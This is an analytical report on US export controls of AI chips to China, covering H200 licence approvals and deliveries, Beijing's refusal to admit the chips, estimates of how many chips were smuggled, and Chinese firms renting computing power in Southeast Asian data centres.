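- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the units that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
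- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips' specifications there before they go to China. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks.** The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep banned users from reaching the chips over a network. The seller must also give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

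The volume condition ties China's supply to American demand for the same model. If Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it can send at most 500,000 to China. The cap tightens as American companies switch to newer chips, because they stop buying the old model while Chinese demand for it may still be growing.

BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, but each could cover a large order. In December 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than 2 million, according to ServerNews. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more.

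The administration defended the sales partly on commercial grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also hoped that access to a good but older chip would slow China's efforts to build its own.

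Lawmakers of both parties had misgivings about the new rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January, the Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips would help its AI developers and its army.

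### How many chips BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, Mast's committee published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had applied to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the committee's figures for four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals, which Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing".

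Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports how some of the orders divided between the two suppliers:

| Buyer | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | not given |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 |

The number 75,000 appears so often in the table that BIS probably set it as the limit on how many chips each buyer can get from each supplier. AMD might struggle to fill its orders, because the volume condition lets it ship the 225,000 chips in the right-hand column only if it has sold at least 450,000 MI325Xs in the United States, and it is not clear that it has.

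An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and an MI325X can count as at most about 1.3 under the rule's TPP limit. The 879,868 approved chips therefore had the computing power of at least about 880,000 H100s. That is nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips China had bought legally since 2020, and about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

### How many chips arrived

The committee's records listed the orders in the table above as "not shipped". By May 2026, the US government had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had started but were very few.

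Nvidia made the first substantial sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China. At the planned price of about $27,000 for an H200, that would be 89,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200, or higher if large buyers got a discount. Sales to China were 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, down from 19 per cent in the year to January 2023.

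A November Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, gives a similar account from the Chinese side. Its sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be about 100,000. Small numbers also entered through intermediaries.

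| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, August to October 2026 | roughly 90,000 |

China seems to have received about 10 per cent of the chips that the US government approved. This estimate leaves out AMD, which has said only that it complies with US export law. Only large AMD deliveries would change the estimate much, and the available records show none.

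The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported. Nvidia may still own most of them, or may have sold them to server makers or dealers in other places. The 600,000 figure might also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it counts these chips as already there, but mainland companies cannot use them until the Chinese government lets the chips in.

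On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left such sales out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that she did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's halt in licensed H200 shipments to China has at least two likely explanations. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had already been refusing most deliveries. If so, Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to warehouses in Hong Kong. Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal that drew attention to chip smuggling, and the board had just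 set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang returned as chief executive later in November, but Nvidia has not announced that it will resume shipments.

### How the early forecasts fared

When the BIS rule came out in January, it was reasonable to expect H200s to make up most of China's new supply. In one forecast from early 2026, they would provide about 60 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year and Huawei's chips about 25 per cent, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made secretly abroad. The total was equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 730,000 H100s at 2.3 H100s per B300, and included about 440,000 H200s.

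Deliveries of about 90,000 H200s are a fifth of that. Output from Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, looks far higher than the forecast. Epoch AI's model implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese companies in 2026, so H200s would make up about 8 per cent of the combined total, and less once smuggled chips are included. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) gives a similar general picture. In August the firm expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026, and considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain.

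The forecast was wrong about the H200 mainly because it assumed that the American decision would determine whether sales went ahead. There was no lack of demand. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if the Chinese government allowed it, according to ServerNews. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by that date, but one of its sources warned that the whole plan depended on approval from Beijing.

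### What Chinese companies ordered instead

Chinese companies have kept looking for American chips they can buy without a licence. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, over $35 billion in all. The card is meant for professional workstations and is much weaker than an H200. The companies want it mainly for running models, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

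Most of these orders will probably go unfilled. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered. Another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, while Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million. dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) puts the first samples in December and commercial deliveries in early 2027, so the cards will add almost nothing to China's supply in 2026.

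These sales may not add much later either. If the RTX PRO 5500 performs just below the limit for chips not meant for data centres, which is about 0.3 of an H100, and the three companies get 10 per cent of their orders, they will receive at most about 90,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could also stop the sales. The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which the Chinese regulator told companies in 2025 to stop buying.

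The orders still show how much these companies want Nvidia's hardware, and so do prices on the unofficial market. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's official price for the eight-chip module was about 1.5 million yuan. The other parts in a complete server are expensive, but they cannot account for most of the difference.

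### Why Beijing refused the chips

Beijing kept H200s out while Huawei could not meet demand and was raising its prices. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added more than half as much computing power as the chips Chinese companies are expected to make in 2026. China's industry ministry and its main planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions about the policy, so most accounts of the reasons for it come from unnamed officials and company staff.

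The reason they give most often is dependence on the United States. Officials had good reason to worry, because in 2025 Washington allowed sales of the H20, banned them and then allowed them again. A company that had built its data centres around the chip could not have known whether it could buy more.

Chinese officials also feared that H200 imports would slow down the country's own chipmakers. In December 2025 they held emergency meetings about the chip and considered requiring buyers to take a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. Officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for.

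Huawei can sell every chip it makes even when Chinese companies also buy from Nvidia. But a company that has enough Nvidia chips has little reason to move its programs to Huawei's. Chinese officials may be willing to accept a shortage now so that Huawei has customers, and better software, when it can make more chips.

Beijing's reported limits fit this explanation. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, among others, buy some H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips to run their models. Chinese chips are weakest at training. The approvals might add up to fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than a quarter of the chips that BIS had approved by May, and actual deliveries were lower still.

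Trade negotiations may also have contributed to Beijing's refusal of H200s. Washington and Beijing were bargaining over chips throughout this period, and the refusal showed that Beijing could do without a concession that Washington considered valuable. There is less direct evidence for this reason than for the other two.

Washington and Beijing therefore both control legal supply. American rules set the limit before April 2025, but in 2026 Beijing set it, at least for the H200. Although BIS approved 880,000 H200s, restoring the American ban would have denied China only about 90,000 chips that year.

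It is harder to tell whether the American controls caused the rest of the loss. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban, and Beijing's orders to cancel purchases came later. The ban may have persuaded Chinese officials that they could not rely on Nvidia, in which case the controls also caused some of the sales lost to Beijing's orders. But officials might have protected Huawei anyway once it had enough chips to sell. The timing fits both explanations, because Huawei was increasing its output in the same months.

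## How many banned chips are smuggled into China?

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so every figure is an estimate built from court cases, news reports and sellers' advertisements. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most detailed of these, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, China has gained more computing power from smuggled chips than from all the AI chips it bought legally since 2020, about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

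### The known cases

Epoch AI started with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that restricted chips had gone to China or disappeared. It left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share that Epoch AI assumes reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | 141,000 | half to all |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | none to all |
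| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | 30,000 | varies |
| Total | about 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 90 per cent of the total, and both cases rest on allegations.

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers in the scheme went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

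Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. Some may have been in storage. An American official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*.

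The news site The Information later alleged much more smuggling, reporting that companies linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China since 2023. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The total also looks too high because, in Mint's breakdown, it includes all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports, yet Nvidia found most of those chips in Southeast Asia. It may include chips that Megaspeed rented to customers and never sent to China.

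Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called that listing a mistake and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips. The department can list a company for a risk of diversion alone, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. According to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*, Reuters obtained records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but these do not show that any hardware reached China.

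There is physical evidence for far fewer chips. A complete server rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents link the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

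### From known cases to a total

To get from the list to a total, Epoch AI has to guess how many of the alleged chips arrived, how accurate the allegations are and how much smuggling nobody has noticed:

total = alleged chips × share that arrived × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Each of these guesses is a range, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. It might pick 60 per cent for Super Micro, 20 per cent for Megaspeed, 85 per cent for accuracy and 30 per cent for detection. With the smaller cases counted in full, these values give about 137,000 H100-equivalents that arrived, 116,000 after the correction for accuracy, and 390,000 after dividing by the detection rate. The simulation repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle total, and the 90 per cent range is what remains after removing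 the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators catch. Epoch AI's median for this rate is about 25 per cent, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), since there is no such figure for chips. It expects investigators to catch a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because when they catch a company, its records can reveal earlier shipments. The range is 10 to 80 per cent in the report's main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

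The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate. It assumes 75 per cent of the Super Micro chips and 50 per cent of the Megaspeed chips arrived, which are the midpoints for those cases. It counts the smaller cases in full and assumes 80 per cent of the reported volume is accurate. That leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents in known cases.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
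|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own median for this half of its work is 530,000, so the midpoints are probably a little generous.

A new smuggling case may show that there is more smuggling than analysts thought, or that investigators are catching more of it, in which case the estimated total need not go up. If an analyst adds the case but keeps the detection rate at 25 per cent, every 1,000 chips in it add 4,000 to the total.

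### Sellers inside China

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling using evidence from the trade inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One seller told the Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers of smuggled chips operated in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to roughly 145,000.

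For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The combined median is 660,000. This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be under 615,000, because both simulations sometimes produce very high totals that pull up the averages.

Averaging the two methods also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors differ. The methods are not fully independent, because both use evidence from five of the smaller cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

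### How the estimates compare

The earliest of the three main estimates comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for that year was 12,500 chips, even if smugglers made a concerted effort.

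Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. If every listing matched these averages, the total would be about 100,000 chips. But most listings gave no stock figure, some were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same goods, so the search is better evidence that the market exists than of its size.

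ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | not given | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | not given | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
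| H100-equivalents, 2025 | not given | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | not given | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on which chips were smuggled than on how many. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips in 2024 were old A100s, each with 0.32 times the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk counted every smuggled chip that year as an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as the H100, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer. Epoch AI has good reasons for its assumption, since the Financial Times described Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most widely available model on the black market, and the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells.

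The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market partly on CNAS's work. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when news of the Super Micro charges broke.

The shipments that officials or researchers can trace individually are tiny in comparison. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade records from 2023 to 2025, and said its findings almost certainly understate the total. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur airport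 in October 2026 and 72 in June. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 800 chips.

### A check from customs records

Trade records provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, because exporters in Malaysia have good reason to hide that restricted chips are going to China, while importers in China have little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs.

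At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips often sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. If the customs values include that premium, the figure falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. Either figure fits easily within Epoch AI's total, since Malaysia is only one of the routes.

But at least part of the gap could have innocent explanations. Malaysia legally assembles many servers. Super Micro's plant in the state of Johor can make up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce. If a Malaysian server without restricted chips goes to China through Hong Kong or Singapore, China may record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong or Singapore. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar effect in trade between China and the United States,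 where shipments through Hong Kong have traditionally made American import figures higher than China's export figures. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these costs are too small to explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

Customs codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so it is impossible to tell from the records how much of the gap is due to smuggling. The records make it less likely that smuggling is trivial, but they are not precise enough to show whether the total is 300,000 H100-equivalents or a million.

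### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling the company's chips into China. He once pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

Nvidia was more cautious than its chief executive. In June 2025 its general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. Yet when the New York Times reported on Megaspeed that October, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

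Huang changed his position at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. He said he believed that "computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", and blamed companies far down the supply chain, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and testified that he learned only later that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Senators of both parties said they did not find him credible.

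His admission does not provide an estimate of how many chips are smuggled, but Nvidia could help to produce one. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built software that can show which country a chip is in, and offered it to customers as an option. It opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory, but since November 2026 it has moved towards requiring location checks from foreign companies that rent out its chips. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended that owners abroad regularly prove that their chips were not in China. This would show which chips had gone missing and who had bought them, for which the simulations now rely on guesses.

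### Did smugglers replace the H20?

If smuggling rose during the three-month ban on H20 sales that began in April 2025, the increase offset part of the lost sales. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in that period. The table compares these chips with one quarter's lost H20 sales, based on the roughly $4 billion fall in Nvidia's H20 revenue. It assumes a price of about $12,000 per H20, which is Epoch AI's estimate of China's total H20 imports (almost $18 billion) divided by ChinaTalk's count (about 1.5 million chips).

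| | H20 sales lost in one quarter | Smuggled chips reported by the Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| Value | about $4 billion | over $1 billion |
| Chips | 333,000 | 24,000 |
| Arithmetic speed, in H100s | 50,000 | 44,000 |
| Memory speed, in H100s | 400,000 | 72,000 at most |

The last figure generously assumes that each smuggled chip reads its memory three times as fast as an H100. On these numbers, the smuggled chips replaced almost nine-tenths of the H20's arithmetic speed, which matters for training, but less than a fifth of its memory speed, which matters for running models.

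The offset was probably smaller than that, because smugglers would probably have brought in some of the chips anyway. Epoch AI's quarterly breakdown implies that they had already moved about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last three months of 2024. The $1 billion covers only the smuggling that reporters found, so it cannot show whether the total rose. Epoch AI's simulation allowed for sellers handling far more chips than usual during the months of the ban, because the Financial Times had found one with almost $400 million in sales. Any jump in the simulation's estimate for that quarter therefore comes partly from this assumption.

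Some evidence suggests that buyers switched to smuggled chips because of the H20 ban, since demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in July, when Washington lifted it. But Nvidia's new chips also contributed to the growth in smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of smuggled chips tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. The rest of the growth came from faster chips, mainly Blackwells, which smugglers would have wanted to sell even if the H20 had stayed legal. The ban probably increased smuggling, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

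Smuggling may have become harder since then. In an interview reported in NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*, Jing Yang of The Information said that American and Singaporean investigations had made it much more difficult. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. The price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial Chinese market roughly tripled in the year to October, which suggests that smugglers were not keeping up with demand.

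### Can smuggled chips train large models?

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI could use its chips together, but smuggled chips belong to many different buyers. A batch of 200 or 300 is enough to run a model for customers or adapt an existing one, but training a leading model from scratch takes thousands.

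Some buyers have got that many. Two of the orders on Epoch AI's list were for 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If these were H100s working at full speed, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 49 days on the smaller order and 24 on the larger, though considerably longer in practice. The rack in Shanghai, whose 72 chips work together as a single machine, shows that smugglers can also deliver large systems whole.

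Keeping a large cluster running is another problem. Some chips fail during a long training run, and Nvidia would not repair smuggled ones. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

Smuggled chips probably matter more for training models than for running them, because China could legally buy the H20, which was weak at training. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China gained in 2024 (range 1 to 40 per cent) and 6 per cent of the capacity it gained for running models (range 1 to 30 per cent).

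Yang said that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China. She also said that companies linked to Alice Huang had won places in DeepSeek's funding rounds by promising to find Nvidia chips on the black market. But Chinese developers could rent Blackwells in other countries, so training on them would not prove that the chips were smuggled.

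## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad?

ChinaTalk and IFP estimate that Chinese companies were renting roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026. Most of the capacity that researchers can trace is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The United States allowed these rentals until November 2026, although it did not let the same companies buy the same chips. The estimates cover the period before the rule changed.

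### Why Chinese companies could rent chips but not buy them

Suppose that in late 2025 a Chinese company wanted 10,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If its Malaysian subsidiary ordered them, Nvidia needed a licence, because the October 2023 rule depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Singaporean company ordered them and rented them all to the Chinese company for five years, Nvidia needed no licence, even though the chips would have done the same work.

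According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside American export law, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But BIS did not say explicitly that a chip could be "for" a company that only rented it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

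The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have closed this gap by treating leases of restricted chips to Chinese customers abroad as violations, according to TechSpot. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and BIS issued milder guidance. Suppliers to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies had to treat that training as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial training remained possible.

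On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence. The end of the worldwide rule had left this unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Data-centre operators that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

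BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered renting, according to National Law Review. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to control renting, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, as WilmerHale notes. The House of Representatives had passed a revised version by May 2026, but industry groups and foreign governments objected to it, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The bill has not become law, so a company challenging the new rule in court could argue that BIS exceeded its authority.

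### Tenants and landlords

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as American rules cut off China. By January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was describing ByteDance as one of the biggest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* he said that Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. He thought a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

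A data-centre company often provides the building, power and cooling for a rented cluster, while a separate cloud company owns the chips and sells time on them. In Johor the main data-centre companies are DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The chip owners include Oracle and a smaller company, Aolani Cloud, through which ByteDance has worked with Nvidia, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ChinaTalk cites.

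ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on large data centres to count the computing capacity at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. These sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor (DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centres and Bridge's MY06) hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on Batam.

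Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad rarely disclose it. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia, and a smaller AI company, INF Tech, uses a cluster with a known number of chips.

ByteDance would probably have rented some of this capacity even without US chip restrictions, because TikTok has hundreds of millions of users outside China and it makes sense to serve them from data centres abroad. Only the renting caused by the restrictions offsets their effect, and nobody has estimated how much of the total that is.

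SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. By comparison, American data centres should have about 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### The chips they could not buy

Some Chinese companies wanted to own the chips in their foreign data centres instead of renting them. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for permission to get 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November. At Nvidia's planned price for China of about $27,000 each, those chips would have cost about $30 billion.

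BIS returned all the applications without action, neither approving nor denying them, so the companies did not get the chips. They had asked for more H200s for Southeast Asia than the roughly 880,000 chips, including AMD's, that BIS approved for all buyers inside China.

Malaysia may have appealed partly because the chips would not have had to pass through Chinese customs, where the government was holding up H200s. Owning the chips would also have removed the risk of a provider ending the lease. ChinaTalk calculates that the refused chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were renting abroad in total.

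### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | Rented capacity, H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 37% |
| IFP, 2026 | about 1.0 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 20% |
| IFP, forecast for the end of 2027, made before the new rule | 2.8 million | 32% |

All these figures are totals, not yearly additions. The IFP figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relies on the South China Morning Post. The percentages are based on ServerNews' rounded totals of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's figure for the 2026 share as nearly a quarter.

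For its April estimate, ChinaTalk listed the known and reported clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes, based on tender documents and press reports. The joint ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor was the biggest uncertainty. ChinaTalk also allowed for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, multiplied the result by a factor for undiscovered rentals, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, as it had for smuggled chips. It called this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties". None of the four major American cloud companies would tell it what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and it knew even less about the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.

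A separate analysis from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is based on the computing power left over after American AI companies had rented theirs. Chinese companies must be renting far less than that, and the analysis concluded that the real figure was probably close to the lower limit.

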